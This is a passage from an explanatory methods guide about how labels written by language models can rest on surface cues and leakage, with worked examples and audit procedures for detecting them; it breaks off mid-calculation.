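# Surface-cue shortcuts in reference labels produced by language models, and how to audit them

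## How surface cues get into labels written by a language model

A reference label, or gold label, is a label that people treat as the correct answer when they train, score or study something else. A team building a spam filter needs messages marked as spam or not spam. A team comparing search engines needs to know which results are relevant to a query, and a political scientist counting negative campaign messages needs to know whether each message is negative. Somebody has to read the texts and assign these labels before the rest of the work can start.

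Trained coders and paid crowd workers used to read and label texts. Language models now do much of this work, and a language model used this way is called a labelling model. The construct is the property that a label should record, such as refusal, relevance or truth. The codebook is the set of written definitions and rules that a human or model annotator has to apply. Even with a good codebook, a labelling model can assign labels based on surface cues, such as the length of the text, a negation, an apology or a repeated keyword, instead of the construct, and these labels look the same as any others in the file.

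### Why models write so many labels

The most obvious reasons to use a language model for labeling are cost and speed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes manual annotation at scale as often costly, slow and inconsistent between annotators. A model can save a lot of time even when people stay involved. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports a 65% time saving in a project that marked up goals, attempts and outcomes in spoken stories, and recommends that people keep verifying the output.

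Papers in leading social science journals now use language models to label data. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers published in eight such journals between 2022 and late 2025. They found 27 papers that used a language model to measure a social concept, for a total of 50 tasks, 47 of which consisted of labelling or coding data. That is a small share of the papers, but in most cases the model's output was used in the main analysis, and Desai and colleagues expect many more such papers. Research about human annotation now relies on labelling models too. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a model extracted the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers.

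AI research has moved further toward labels written by models. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers, and each verdict of right or wrong is a label. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark for language models. A language model did at least some of the scoring in 25.8% of the papers from January to August 2024, and in 40.3% of those from the same months of 2026. Direct human judging fell from 9.8% to 4.7% over the same period. About half of the papers used test material that a model had generated.

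Wang's percentages also come from labels produced by a language model, which read the papers and coded how each benchmark worked. Wang checked a sample of 100 papers by hand and found that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not check the coding of the scoring methods. The rise in model scoring remains under an assumed error of 5% in each period, so the increase is probably real.

On average, recent language models produce decent labels. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean each independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same codebooks as 13 language models. They measured agreement on a chance-corrected scale, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed best, their average agreement with one another was 0.61. Agreement between the models and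 the researchers on these tasks was between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except the oldest. The researchers had no joint training or practice round, and they accept that a trained team would probably agree more closely. They still conclude that agreement gives little reason to prefer careful human coders to recent models.

Two years earlier, in *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) called the match between model-made and human data superficial. They compared five types of data, from task labels to free text, and found that models missed minority perspectives and complicated preferences. Because those models were older, Nakamura and colleagues give a better estimate of how often a current model agrees with a person. But an average agreement rate doesn't show which texts the model gets wrong, or how it reached its correct labels.

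### What a shortcut is

A surface feature is a property of a text that a program can compute without understanding the text, such as its word count or the presence of a phrase. A surface feature that correlates with the label is a cue. For example, people who decline a request often apologise, so an apology is fair evidence of a refusal. A shortcut is a rule that assigns the label based on the cue instead of the construct the label is meant to capture, such as labelling every text that contains an apology as a refusal.

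A shortcut gives the right answer whenever the cue and the construct occur together, which may be most of the time, so agreement with human labels is weak evidence against a shortcut. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement shows a measuring instrument is reliable, meaning that it gives the same reading as another instrument, but not that it is valid, meaning that it measures the intended thing.

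Human coders can also share the model's shortcut. Pita describes an experiment in which Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human raters to judge romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates, then compared the ratings with whether the two people had exchanged contact details. The ratings of model and humans correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. Validating the model against the human raters would have counted this shared mistake as evidence of the model's accuracy. This is a single study, and its task was closer to predicting an event than to applying a codebook, but the same thing could happen wherever annotators and models rely on the same misleading cue.

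A related failure, which Wang and Song (2026) call a memory shortcut, occurs when a model takes a label from what it remembers rather than from the text. For *When the Text Is Silent*, they wrote short texts about people who shared a name with a celebrity. Some of the texts gave no information about the person's work, so the only label the instructions allowed for occupation was that the text did not settle it. One of three commercial models filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it did for made-up names. Of the unsupported labels it produced for occupation, age and country, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so a check against facts about the celebrity would have passed them. In a surface-cue shortcut, the model instead responds to something that is in the text but is the wrong basis for the label.

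### Give-away words in the SNLI dataset

Researchers learned to look for cues in labelled data before language models became annotators. The best-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015. Each item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, with a label. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if it does neither. Crowd workers were given photo captions as premises and wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one per label.

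Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise there is no inference to judge, so the classifier should have done little better than the majority baseline, the score a system gets by always giving the most common label. In SNLI, where the three labels are almost equally frequent, that baseline was 34.3%, but the classifier got 67.0% right. On MultiNLI, a later corpus that covers more kinds of text, it got 52% to 54% against a baseline of about 35%. A classifier that sees only surface features or a deliberately incomplete input is a surface-only baseline.

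It could score so well because the workers had habits. For contradictions, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that the people in the photo were asleep, since sleeping conflicts with almost any activity. For entailments, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". For neutral hypotheses, they often added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

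The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their example described two dogs running through a field, then gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and a sentence about puppies running to catch a stick as the neutral case. The classifier relied on many small habits together rather than on any single word, and even the most telling words were fairly rare.

The cues had inflated systems' scores on the test. Gururangan and colleagues split the test items by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled them correctly. The strongest of three leading systems, which received both sentences as input, scored 86.5% on the whole test, 93.4% on the items the classifier got right, and 72.7% on the items it got wrong.

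Few of these labels were wrong. A sentence saying that nobody is outdoors does contradict a caption about a crowd in a park. Gururangan and colleagues stress that such patterns, which they call artifacts, do not make any particular example incorrect. The defect is in the dataset as a whole, where negation appears far too often with one label. Labels from a language model can have this defect, but they can also have a worse one. Which to expect depends on how the labels were produced.

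### Three routes into the labels

In the SNLI route, someone chooses the label first, and a writer then produces a text to fit it. A language model can take the writer's place. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that models given the SNLI workers' instructions also leave give-away words. The label can also come first in data for training chatbots. Much of that training uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with a label saying which is better. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis*, describe a method in which a model writes one answer that follows a stated principle and another that violates it, so the label is settled before either answer exists. The label is correct if the model follows its instructions, but the texts are less varied. For example, a model that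 has to write a thousand refusals may open nearly all of them with an apology.

Surface cues can also get into labels when a model labels existing text, such as an interview, a social media post or a chatbot's answer. A shortcut then produces wrong labels where the cue is present without the construct, or the construct without the cue. Cue-dependent error is labelling error whose rate differs between items with the cue and items without it. The study of Mandarin stories mentions "keyword traps" among the weaknesses of its labelling models.

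Pita's most serious case comes from this route. Ashwin and colleagues had four language models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts, using nineteen codes that sociologists had developed. For ten of the codes, the best model's errors varied with who was speaking. On low educational ambition, the errors differed so much between refugees and hosts, and between parents of sons and parents of daughters, that an analyst could have reported the opposite of the real relationship. A conventional classifier trained on the sociologists' own labels showed such errors for only one code, so the difficulty of the task does not explain them. Pita's reading, that the model picked up surface features that vary with refugee status and a child's sex, is plausible but unproven. Ashwin and colleagues established the pattern of the errors but not the mechanism, and suspected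 that the model had seen too little text from these populations in training.

Some labels are assigned without anyone reading the text. They come from a record of which model wrote the item, which prompt produced it, or which dataset it belonged to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call such a label provenance-inherited, meaning that it is a function of the condition that produced the item and does not result from a reading that is blind to that condition. Tan and colleagues describe a preference dataset whose builders assumed that a larger model, with more worked examples in its prompt, writes better answers, and labelled the pairs accordingly.

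Chen and colleagues point out that a label inherited from a text's provenance can be correct and still be useless for checking whether a system understands the construct. A text's origin usually affects its style, length and layout, and a system that recognises these cues can assign the correct label without understanding the construct.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this can matter. He trained detectors of malicious prompts on 18 pooled datasets, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A detector could label every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. The usual test is cross-validation, which splits the data into parts (five in this case) and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. Fomin reports the results as AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive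 item above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

One detector reached an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appeared in both training and test. Its AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets for testing. Accuracy also dropped on datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, so datasets with only one kind of prompt do not fully explain the decline. Leakage is information that reveals the label and should not have been available to the labelling model or to the system being scored. The identity of the source dataset is a common form of leakage.

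A real dataset may combine these routes. When a model writes a text to fit a label, the text's origin also determines its label, and a model that labels existing texts may see the name of the source file. For any set of labels, it is useful to know what determined each label and whether that happened before or after the text was written.

### An invented example

The labelling of existing texts is the route where a shortcut does the most damage to individual labels, and an invented example shows how little of that damage an agreement score may reveal. A team has 2,000 answers from a chatbot and wants to know which of them are refusals, that is, answers that decline to do what the user asked. A labelling model marks each answer "refusal" or "not refusal". The cue is an apology phrase such as "I'm sorry", which appears in 800 of the answers. Because the example is invented, the true status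 of every answer is known:

| | Refusal, labelled refusal | Refusal, labelled not refusal | Not a refusal, labelled refusal | Not a refusal, labelled not refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 540 | 20 | 160 | 80 | 800 |
| No apology | 80 | 100 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| All answers | 620 | 120 | 180 | 1,080 | 2,000 |

The model correctly labels 620 refusals and 1,080 other answers, or 85% of the 2,000. The majority baseline is 63%, since 1,260 of the answers are not refusals. Its count of refusals is also nearly right, at 800 compared with the true 740.

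Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce, by asking how often two annotators would agree if each handed out labels at random but kept to their usual proportions. In the invented example the model says "refusal" 40% of the time and the truth is "refusal" 37% of the time. Both would land on "refusal" in 0.40 × 0.37 = 14.8% of cases, and both on "not refusal" in 0.60 × 0.63 = 37.8%, which gives a chance agreement of 52.6%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

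kappa = (0.85 − 0.526) / (1 − 0.526) = 0.68

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A result of 0.68 would satisfy many research teams. It is above the 0.61 that Nakamura and colleagues found among themselves on their more reliable tasks, although they used a related measure rather than kappa. The 85% would also pass the threshold in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers use human evaluation. A model coded most of the papers in that study, which reports the model's labels for every question on which it was more than 75% accurate in a validation sample. Closer checks are not routine. In the journals that Desai and colleagues examined, researchers usually compared the model's output with a gold standard, most often by percentage agreement or a correlation, without correcting for chance. They reported no validation for eight of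 the 50 tasks.

The labels look much less reliable in the individual rows of the invented table. Of the 240 answers that apologise but do not refuse, the model labels 160 (two thirds) as refusals. This group would include an answer that says sorry about a cancelled flight and then explains how to claim a refund. Of the 1,020 non-refusals without an apology, the model gets only 20 (2%) wrong. With real refusals, the model does worse when there is no apology. It misses 100 of the 180 without one (more than half), but only 20 of the 560 with one (under 4%). It would often miss a curt "That is not something I can help with."

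In this invented set, an apology is evidence of a refusal, since 70% of the answers with an apology are real refusals, compared with 15% of those without. The model gives the apology far more weight than that justifies, but it still correctly labels 80 answers with an apology as non-refusals and finds 80 refusals that contain no apology. If the team used these labels to compare two chatbots that refused equally often, the one that apologised more would appear to refuse more.

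An auditor, who has to decide whether the labels are fit for use, does not know the true status of any answer. In real data, as Nakamura and colleagues observe, the truth is generally unobserved, and the nearest substitute is a new set of labels from people, who may disagree among themselves. The auditor starts with only the texts and the model's labels, so the eight counts combine into four. Of the answers with an apology, the model labelled 700 as refusals and 100 as not refusals. Of the others, it labelled 100 as refusals and 1,100 as not refusals. A model that labelled all 2,000 answers correctly could have produced the same four counts.

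## Checking what the labelling model was shown

An auditor can begin without statistics, by recovering the exact input behind each label and looking for anything that gives the answer away. This input is the full text sent to the model: the instructions, the codebook, any worked examples, the item and whatever a program attached to it. Checking only the prompt template can miss leaks, because they often occur in the parts that a program fills in. If nobody kept the final prompts, the auditor can rerun the code that built them.

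Suppose the logs in the invented example contain only the codebook, the user's request and the chatbot's answer. The apology in 800 of the answers is a cue but not leakage, because it is part of what the model had to judge. A file name such as "refused_requests.csv" in the prompt would be leakage, because the team wanted the model to judge only the answer.

The same text can be proper evidence for a labelling model and leakage for the system that the labels will train or score. For example, a model that records how a court case ended should be given the ending, which should be withheld from a system that predicts it. The auditor therefore needs the inputs to both the labelling model and the system. Most published cases of leakage concern the system being scored, but nearly all of these leaks could also occur in a labelling prompt.

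### When the text states the answer

Court registries publish decisions with metadata, such as the type of court and the form of the decision, that can easily be used as labels. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) built classification tasks from the registries of five countries and checked how often the document contained its own label. For example, a Polish judgment has the heading "Wyrok" (judgment), and a Dutch advisory opinion includes the line "Conclusie", the name of its category. No language model wrote these labels, but the same problem can arise with any labelled document.

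Ovcharov's check is a keyword scan that uses no model. It searches the first 1,500 characters of the text for the names of the possible labels and returns the longest one it finds. If it finds none, it returns the most common label. The scan identified the form of Dutch decisions correctly 96% of the time, against a majority baseline of 50%. It was right 84% of the time on the type of French court and 66% on the form of Polish judgments, both against a baseline of 33%. None of the nine language models beat it by more than seven points on the Polish task.

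A scan like this takes a few lines of code, but it finds only the names of labels, so a person has to check for indirect wording. For *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues used a language model to extract the outcomes of 32,030 claims from UK employment tribunal judgments. They used these outcomes as training labels for classifiers that received only a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. A model had written the summaries under a prompt meant to keep outcomes out, but in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%), at least one of two expert annotators marked language that revealed the result.

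Watson and colleagues then looked for the phrases responsible. Their simplest classifiers used 5,000 three-word phrases, and a language model flagged 200 of them, such as "respondents failed to", as revealing. A classifier that used only those 200 phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had the full summaries. But when they retrained a classifier without those phrases, it did almost as well as the original.

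That second result is less reassuring than it seems, because the list of phrases is unreliable. On a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor and a PhD candidate agreed only 73% of the time on which ones leaked, and the model agreed with the professor 53% of the time. Some of the 200 phrases may be fair evidence, and removing them probably left other revealing phrases in the text. The experts' marks on whole claims are better evidence of how common the leak was, because the experts could see the wording in context.

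A summary can also leak the answer when its source does not. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of court cases. A model extracted the facts of each case, and other systems predicted who won. Early versions of the facts included verdicts and awards. The team rewrote the extraction prompt until a second model, asked to name the winner from the facts alone, found no real leaks. A simple text classifier still picked up settlement language and stock phrases that revealed little in any single case but predicted the outcome across many.

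When Spangher and colleagues read 60 cases by hand, they found that the model had made up the facts for five cases in one group of 20. The source documents for those five were court forms containing no facts, and four of the five cases had the positive label. The researchers removed 2,639 rows that came from such documents, about 5% of that group's data, and 94% of the removed rows were positive. Searching the original documents could not have revealed this leak, because the extraction had created it. Where a model has summarised or cleaned the items, the auditor has to compare a sample of its output with the originals.

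### Metadata and other programs' output

Some leaks come from how the text was collected. All 1,000 Lithuanian documents in Ovcharov's collection began with a header from the court portal that listed the type of case and its subject. Removing the header lowered the scan's accuracy on one task from 75% to 49%. This kind of leak is easy to fix, since the header was never part of the decision.

Metadata can reveal the label without stating it. In the patent data that Spangher and colleagues collected, an examiner's record on other applications predicted an application's success with an AUC of 0.681, while a simple classifier that used the application's text reached only 0.654 to 0.658. An examiner's name in the prompt could therefore give a model more predictive information than that classifier got from the text. Names, dates, file paths and identification numbers are all worth checking in this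 way.

The most direct leak is a label from another classifier. Teams sometimes add one to help the model, but the model may simply copy it. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judge recordings of speech. In one set-up, the models received a written description of the recording's pitch and other acoustic features instead of the audio. They named the speaker's emotion correctly at most 19% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight emotions. When a specialist classifier's prediction was added to the description, five of the six models reached 80%, exactly the classifier's own accuracy.

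Park and colleagues then supplied the audio together with a deliberately wrong emotion label. Five of the six models fell to 10% accuracy or below, including one that had scored 47% from the audio alone. The sixth dropped from 68% to 38%. When they repeated the test with wrong labels for the language of the recording, four models were still at least 97% accurate. The other two followed the wrong label more often, and they had also been the least accurate from the audio alone. A supplied label seems to mislead a model most when the model has trouble judging the item for itself, and teams are most tempted to supply one in those same cases.

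The position of the label in the prompt matters too. One model repeated a wrong emotion label for 45% of the recordings when the label came after the question, and for 99% when it appeared as a hint in the scoring instructions. An auditor who reads only the item and the question could miss the label.

### Context that only some items receive

Each input can look normal on its own while the set as a whole leaks the labels. Spangher and colleagues had to withdraw a patents task for this reason. Each row contained a patent claim, which states what the applicant wants to protect, and eight earlier documents. A row was positive if the examiner had rejected the claim. In positive rows, the eight documents were the one the examiner had cited and seven others from the same technical field. Claims that the examiner had not rejected had no cited document to include, so the mix of documents depended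 on the label.

The cited document was therefore present in 99.66% of positive rows and in none of the negative ones. Its presence alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.998. It was also in the last position 86.6% of the time, so a model could learn to find it by its position.

High accuracy on the task was poor evidence that a model could compare a claim with earlier inventions. Examiners reject some claims for reasons unrelated to earlier documents, such as unclear wording. A text model distinguished these rejections from the negative rows about as well (AUC 0.835) as it did rejections based on earlier documents (0.840). Spangher and colleagues concluded that anyone using the rows to test whether a model finds the relevant document must first hold out the cited one and shuffle the order.

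A labelling pipeline could have this kind of leak if, for example, it attached a moderator's note only to posts that users had reported. To find such a leak, the auditor lists every component of the input and counts how often it appears with each label. The auditor should also compare order and length across labels, because a component that every item receives can still vary in position or length.

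### Labels that record only a condition

Some datasets have no labelling input to rebuild, because nobody read the items to label them. Each label follows from the condition that produced the item, and Chen and colleagues call such labels provenance-inherited. An auditor can look for them by counting the labels under each condition. If all the items under a condition share one label, as in most of the datasets that Fomin pooled, those labels may be inherited. The count alone does not prove this, since a blind reader might also give every item from one source the same label. The auditor needs a record of how the labels were assigned, so Chen and colleagues ask dataset builders to state this and to release the field that records the condition.

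Their own measurements show that surface features can reveal a text's condition almost perfectly. They trained simple predictors on features such as length, punctuation and fragments of words to identify which of two answers a dataset labelled as preferred. The best predictor was right for 99.6% of pairs in a dataset with provenance-inherited labels, which some of the researchers had helped to build, and for 55% to 67% of pairs in four public preference sets.

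Of the four public sets, MT-Bench had the labels that were most predictable from surface features, and its labels are human votes. This goes against Chen and colleagues' account, under which labels from people who read the answers should be harder to predict than labels that follow from a condition. They cannot tell whether their definition is incomplete or whether people were largely voting for longer answers. A blind human reading removes the leak through the condition, but the reader may still rely on surface cues.

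### Long inputs that hide a leak in one part

Many models now work as agents that call other programs, known as tools, and receive the results as text. The combined results form a tool trace, which can be long and varied. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* that checking the whole trace can miss a leak in a single tool's output.

The task was to predict whether a T-cell receptor, a protein that immune cells use to recognise threats, binds to a given protein fragment. A small language model trained on examples that included the results of five tools reached an AUC of 0.81 on new fragments, while a model without the tool results performed at chance. The obvious interpretation was that the model had learned to use biological evidence.

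To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict binding from the text of the tool results, using weighted counts of words or short character strings. Its AUC on the full trace was between 0.47 and 0.49, which suggested that there was no leak. They then trained a separate classifier on each tool's output. The classifier for one tool, which estimates how mutations affect a protein's stability, had an AUC of 0.64.

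The signal came from a file name containing an identifier from a public database of protein structures. The fragment "_21" was more common with binding, and "_17" was more common without it. The identifiers contain no biological information, but they were correlated with the labels in this dataset. Counts of whole words missed the pattern, probably because a new identifier counts as a new word even though part of it may have appeared before.

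Adding the other four tools' outputs one at a time steadily lowered the classifier's AUC from 0.64 to 0.49. Adding artificial text unrelated to the labels had the same effect. Extra text gives a simple classifier more patterns that fit the training labels by accident, and it makes the few useful characters a smaller share of what the classifier counts. A language model may still pick out the file name, so an auditor should test each source separately, including metadata, retrieved documents and earlier messages, as well as the whole input. Separate tests can miss a clue that depends on two sources together.

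### Testing whether a model uses the leak

A classifier or a keyword scan can show that a leak is available, but not that the language model used it. To test whether it did, the auditor can redact the suspect information by replacing every occurrence with a neutral placeholder, then run the same model again and compare the results. When Liu and colleagues redacted the database identifiers, their model's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.50. To check whether the unfamiliar placeholders had caused the drop, they redacted the sequences of the protein fragments instead as a control, and the AUC stayed at 0.82. This is strong evidence that the model depended on the identifiers in that setting, though the test covered only one benchmark and one small model.

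The auditor has to test the model that produced the labels, because models may differ greatly in how much they depend on the same leak. Ovcharov masked the label names in the six tasks where his scan had beaten the majority baseline, then reran nine models on each task. Accuracy fell significantly in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and task. In the task on the form of Dutch decisions, Qwen3 32B dropped from 99.8% to 52.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 0.1 points. In the task on the type of French court, where the scan had reached 84%, the median loss was 1.1 points.

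A model that stays accurate after redaction may still be relying on leaked information. The masked Dutch documents still named the office that issues every advisory opinion, so a model could infer the label from the office's name. Redaction also doesn't remove what a model has memorised about a well-known person or document.

The test is simpler for a labelling model than for a system being scored, because the auditor does not need the correct labels. Redacting information that was not legitimate evidence should change few labels beyond those that change in the control or when the model labels the same input twice.

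### A checklist for the inputs

| Check | What a failure implies |
|---|---|
| Can the auditor rebuild the exact input behind every label? | Nobody can rule out leakage. The team should relabel at least a sample and keep the full prompts. |
| Is the input free of text that states the answer, apart from legitimate evidence? | High scores may come from copying. The team should mask the answer, rerun the model and report both results. |
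| Do summaries contain only what the source documents support? | The model that wrote the summaries may have created the leak. The team should extract the facts again or remove the affected items. |
| Are headers, file names and other metadata unrelated to the label? | The model may be recognising a source. The team should remove these fields and relabel. |
| Is the prompt free of labels from other classifiers? | The new labels may be copies, and their agreement with the old ones is no evidence of accuracy. The team should relabel without them. |
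| Does every component appear equally often, and in the same positions, with each label? | The layout of the input may reveal the label. The team should build all inputs in the same way or withdraw the task. |
| Did someone, or a model, read each item without knowing the condition that produced it? | The labels may be correct, but agreement with them does not show that a system understands the construct. The team needs blind labels. |
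| Do the labels stay the same when the auditor redacts a suspected leak? | If a control redaction changes little, the model probably used the leak. The team should not rely on the affected labels. |

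## Predicting the labels from surface features alone

After checking the inputs, the auditor can measure how well a surface-only baseline, like the hypothesis-only classifier for SNLI, predicts the labels. This needs only the texts and the model's labels, so the auditor can do it before paying anyone to label by hand.

In the invented example, the simplest baseline is the rule "apology means refusal". The model labelled 700 of the 800 answers with an apology as refusals, and 1,100 of the other 1,200 as not refusals. The rule therefore matches 1,800 of the 2,000 labels, or 90%, while the majority baseline (always answering "not refusal") matches 60%. Apologies predict this model's labels well, but showing whether the model relies on them too much requires human labels.

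A real auditor has to find the cue first, and a careless search can produce false positives or miss cues.

### TruthfulQA, a benchmark with cues in its answers

TruthfulQA is a useful example for the procedure because people wrote it and have already repaired it once. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) published its 817 questions, which some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The original multiple-choice version gave each question one correct answer and several wrong ones.

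*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory pick the correct answer 79.6% of the time with the question hidden. If one answer implies another, it cannot be the only correct one, so the tree eliminates it. The tree also favours the answer least like the others, because many of the wrong answers were paraphrases of each other. In practice, with a language model making these two judgements, the tree got about 67% right, compared with 22% for random guessing.

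The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that has one true and one false answer for each of 790 questions. This ruled out the tricks that depend on having several wrong answers, but other cues remained. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, without the questions. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. Their project page compares this accuracy with a public leaderboard, where only two of 18 models scored higher. The comparison is loose, since those models were answering the questions, but it shows that cues alone could produce a respectable score.

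As in SNLI, people rather than models left these cues, and the same procedure works on any set of labels.

### Choosing the features

The auditor should write down the features before looking at how they relate to the labels. Someone who tests 100 irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance level can expect about five false alarms. A list made in advance also lets readers see which cues the audit could have found. Namjoo and colleagues used these six:

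- whether the answer opens with a negation, such as "No" or "There is no"
- how many negation words it contains
- what share of its words are hedges, such as "probably" or "often"
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its words are, measured as the number of different words divided by the total

None of these six features requires the question or any knowledge of the facts. The team designed the list with TruthfulQA in mind, and an earlier version had ten features, so the TruthfulQA result may be partly due to tailoring. This is less of a concern for the 13 other benchmarks, where the team used the same six features.

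A short list of features makes the result easy to interpret and suits small samples, because the classifier has few weights to fit. But it misses any cue left off the list. On SNLI, the six features reached an AUC of only 0.591, although Gururangan and colleagues had found strong cues there by using the words themselves.

A bag-of-words classifier can find cues that nobody expected. It uses the count of every word in a text, and often of pairs of neighbouring words, but otherwise ignores word order. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tried this on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared the classifiers' predictions with the correct answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, because the benchmarks had between two and seven possible answers. Kappa was above 0.2 for nine benchmarks and above 0.6 for two of them,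 one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning.

A bag of words can have too many features for the sample. Two of the 19 benchmarks had only 95 items, and 95 short texts can contain hundreds of different words. A classifier with hundreds of weights can reproduce 95 labels perfectly even if the labels are random. To guard against this, Pacchiardi and colleagues penalised large weights, chose the settings on one part of the data and reported the score on another. For nine of the benchmarks, a small set of readability and word-variety measures did better than any set of word counts when the settings were chosen.

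They also found that TF-IDF, a common adjustment that gives less weight to words that occur in many texts, usually made the predictions worse. The words that reveal a label are often frequent, so an audit should start with plain word counts.

The auditor can also give the classifier, often a language model, only part of the input, such as the answers without the question, and let it find its own patterns. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model that reached 83% on the repaired TruthfulQA from the answer options alone. This is well above the 68.9% from six features but harder to interpret. Language models are trained on a lot of text about common misconceptions, so this one may have used that knowledge rather than surface cues to pick the true answers.

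One way to separate knowledge from cues is to test a language model before and after training it on other items from the same dataset. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, using questions about images and videos without showing the model the images or videos. On VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos of rooms, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects, the score went from 34.2 to 33.6. GPT-4o, a larger model, answered 52.3% of the MMMU questions correctly without the images. Its success on MMMU probably came from knowledge, while VSI-Bench had patterns that a model could learn from the questions and answers.

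A short list of features is a sensible start for most audits, followed by a bag-of-words classifier to find what the list missed. Even a strong classifier will miss a cue that depends on two parts of an item if it receives only one of them. For example, a labelling model might call a document relevant whenever the document repeats the query's words. A classifier that receives only the document can't detect this, so the auditor would have to add the overlap between query and document as a feature. A low score is therefore only a lower limit on how predictable the labels are.

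### Fitting the classifier

Namjoo and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆))

Here x₁ to x₆ are the six feature values of an answer. Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that best reproduce the training labels. The team first put the features on a common scale, so that a word count of 12 would not outweigh a hedging share of 0.07.

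A more powerful classifier might score higher, but it might do so by learning the construct the labels are meant to measure. If a classifier can recognise a refusal from its meaning, its success is not evidence that surface cues predict the labels. Six numbers describing the form of an answer contain too little information for a classifier to recognise a refusal that way.

The auditor must score the classifier on items it did not train on. Five-fold cross-validation does this for every item. Related items must stay in the same part of the data, called a fold, or the classifier may recognise a test item from related items in the training data. Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to each TruthfulQA question together. In the fact-checking dataset VitaminC, they sorted 54,012 claims into 18,828 groups of related claims.

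Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters by using a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the answers in VSI-Bench from features of the questions. It scored 43.0 when they assigned questions to folds at random, but 38.8 when they kept all the questions about one room in the same fold. A baseline built from the most frequent answers scored 34.0, so grouping removed almost half of the apparent gain over the baseline. On CV-Bench, grouping the questions by image lowered the score only from 56.1 to 55.7. They recommend reporting both the random and the grouped scores.

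In the invented example, the auditor would put answers to the same request, and any near-copies, in the same fold, because chatbots tend to repeat stock refusals. If copies of one refusal appear in several folds, a bag-of-words model can recognise the whole sentence. A real cue such as an apology can still be detected after grouping, because it also appears in unrelated answers.

Features can also leak the labels. Brown and colleagues used some features that depend on the labels, such as the average size of a type of object in other questions. This is legitimate if the average comes from the training folds, but a feature calculated from the test item's own label reveals that label. They check for this by shuffling the labels in the test fold and recomputing the features, none of which should change.

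### Comparing the score with chance

Accuracy can be high simply because one label is much more common than the others. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with one correct answer in four, the six features predicted the labels with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 68.9% on TruthfulQA. Calling every OpenBookQA answer wrong would also give 75% accuracy, and the AUC of 0.542 shows that the features contain little information about the labels. For this reason, Namjoo and colleagues treat AUC as their main measure.

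For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is easy to calculate by hand. In the invented example, an apology is present in 87.5% of the answers that the model labelled as refusals (700 of 800) and absent from 91.7% of the others (1,100 of 1,200). If ties count as half, the AUC is the average of these two rates:

AUC = (0.875 + 0.917) / 2 = 0.90

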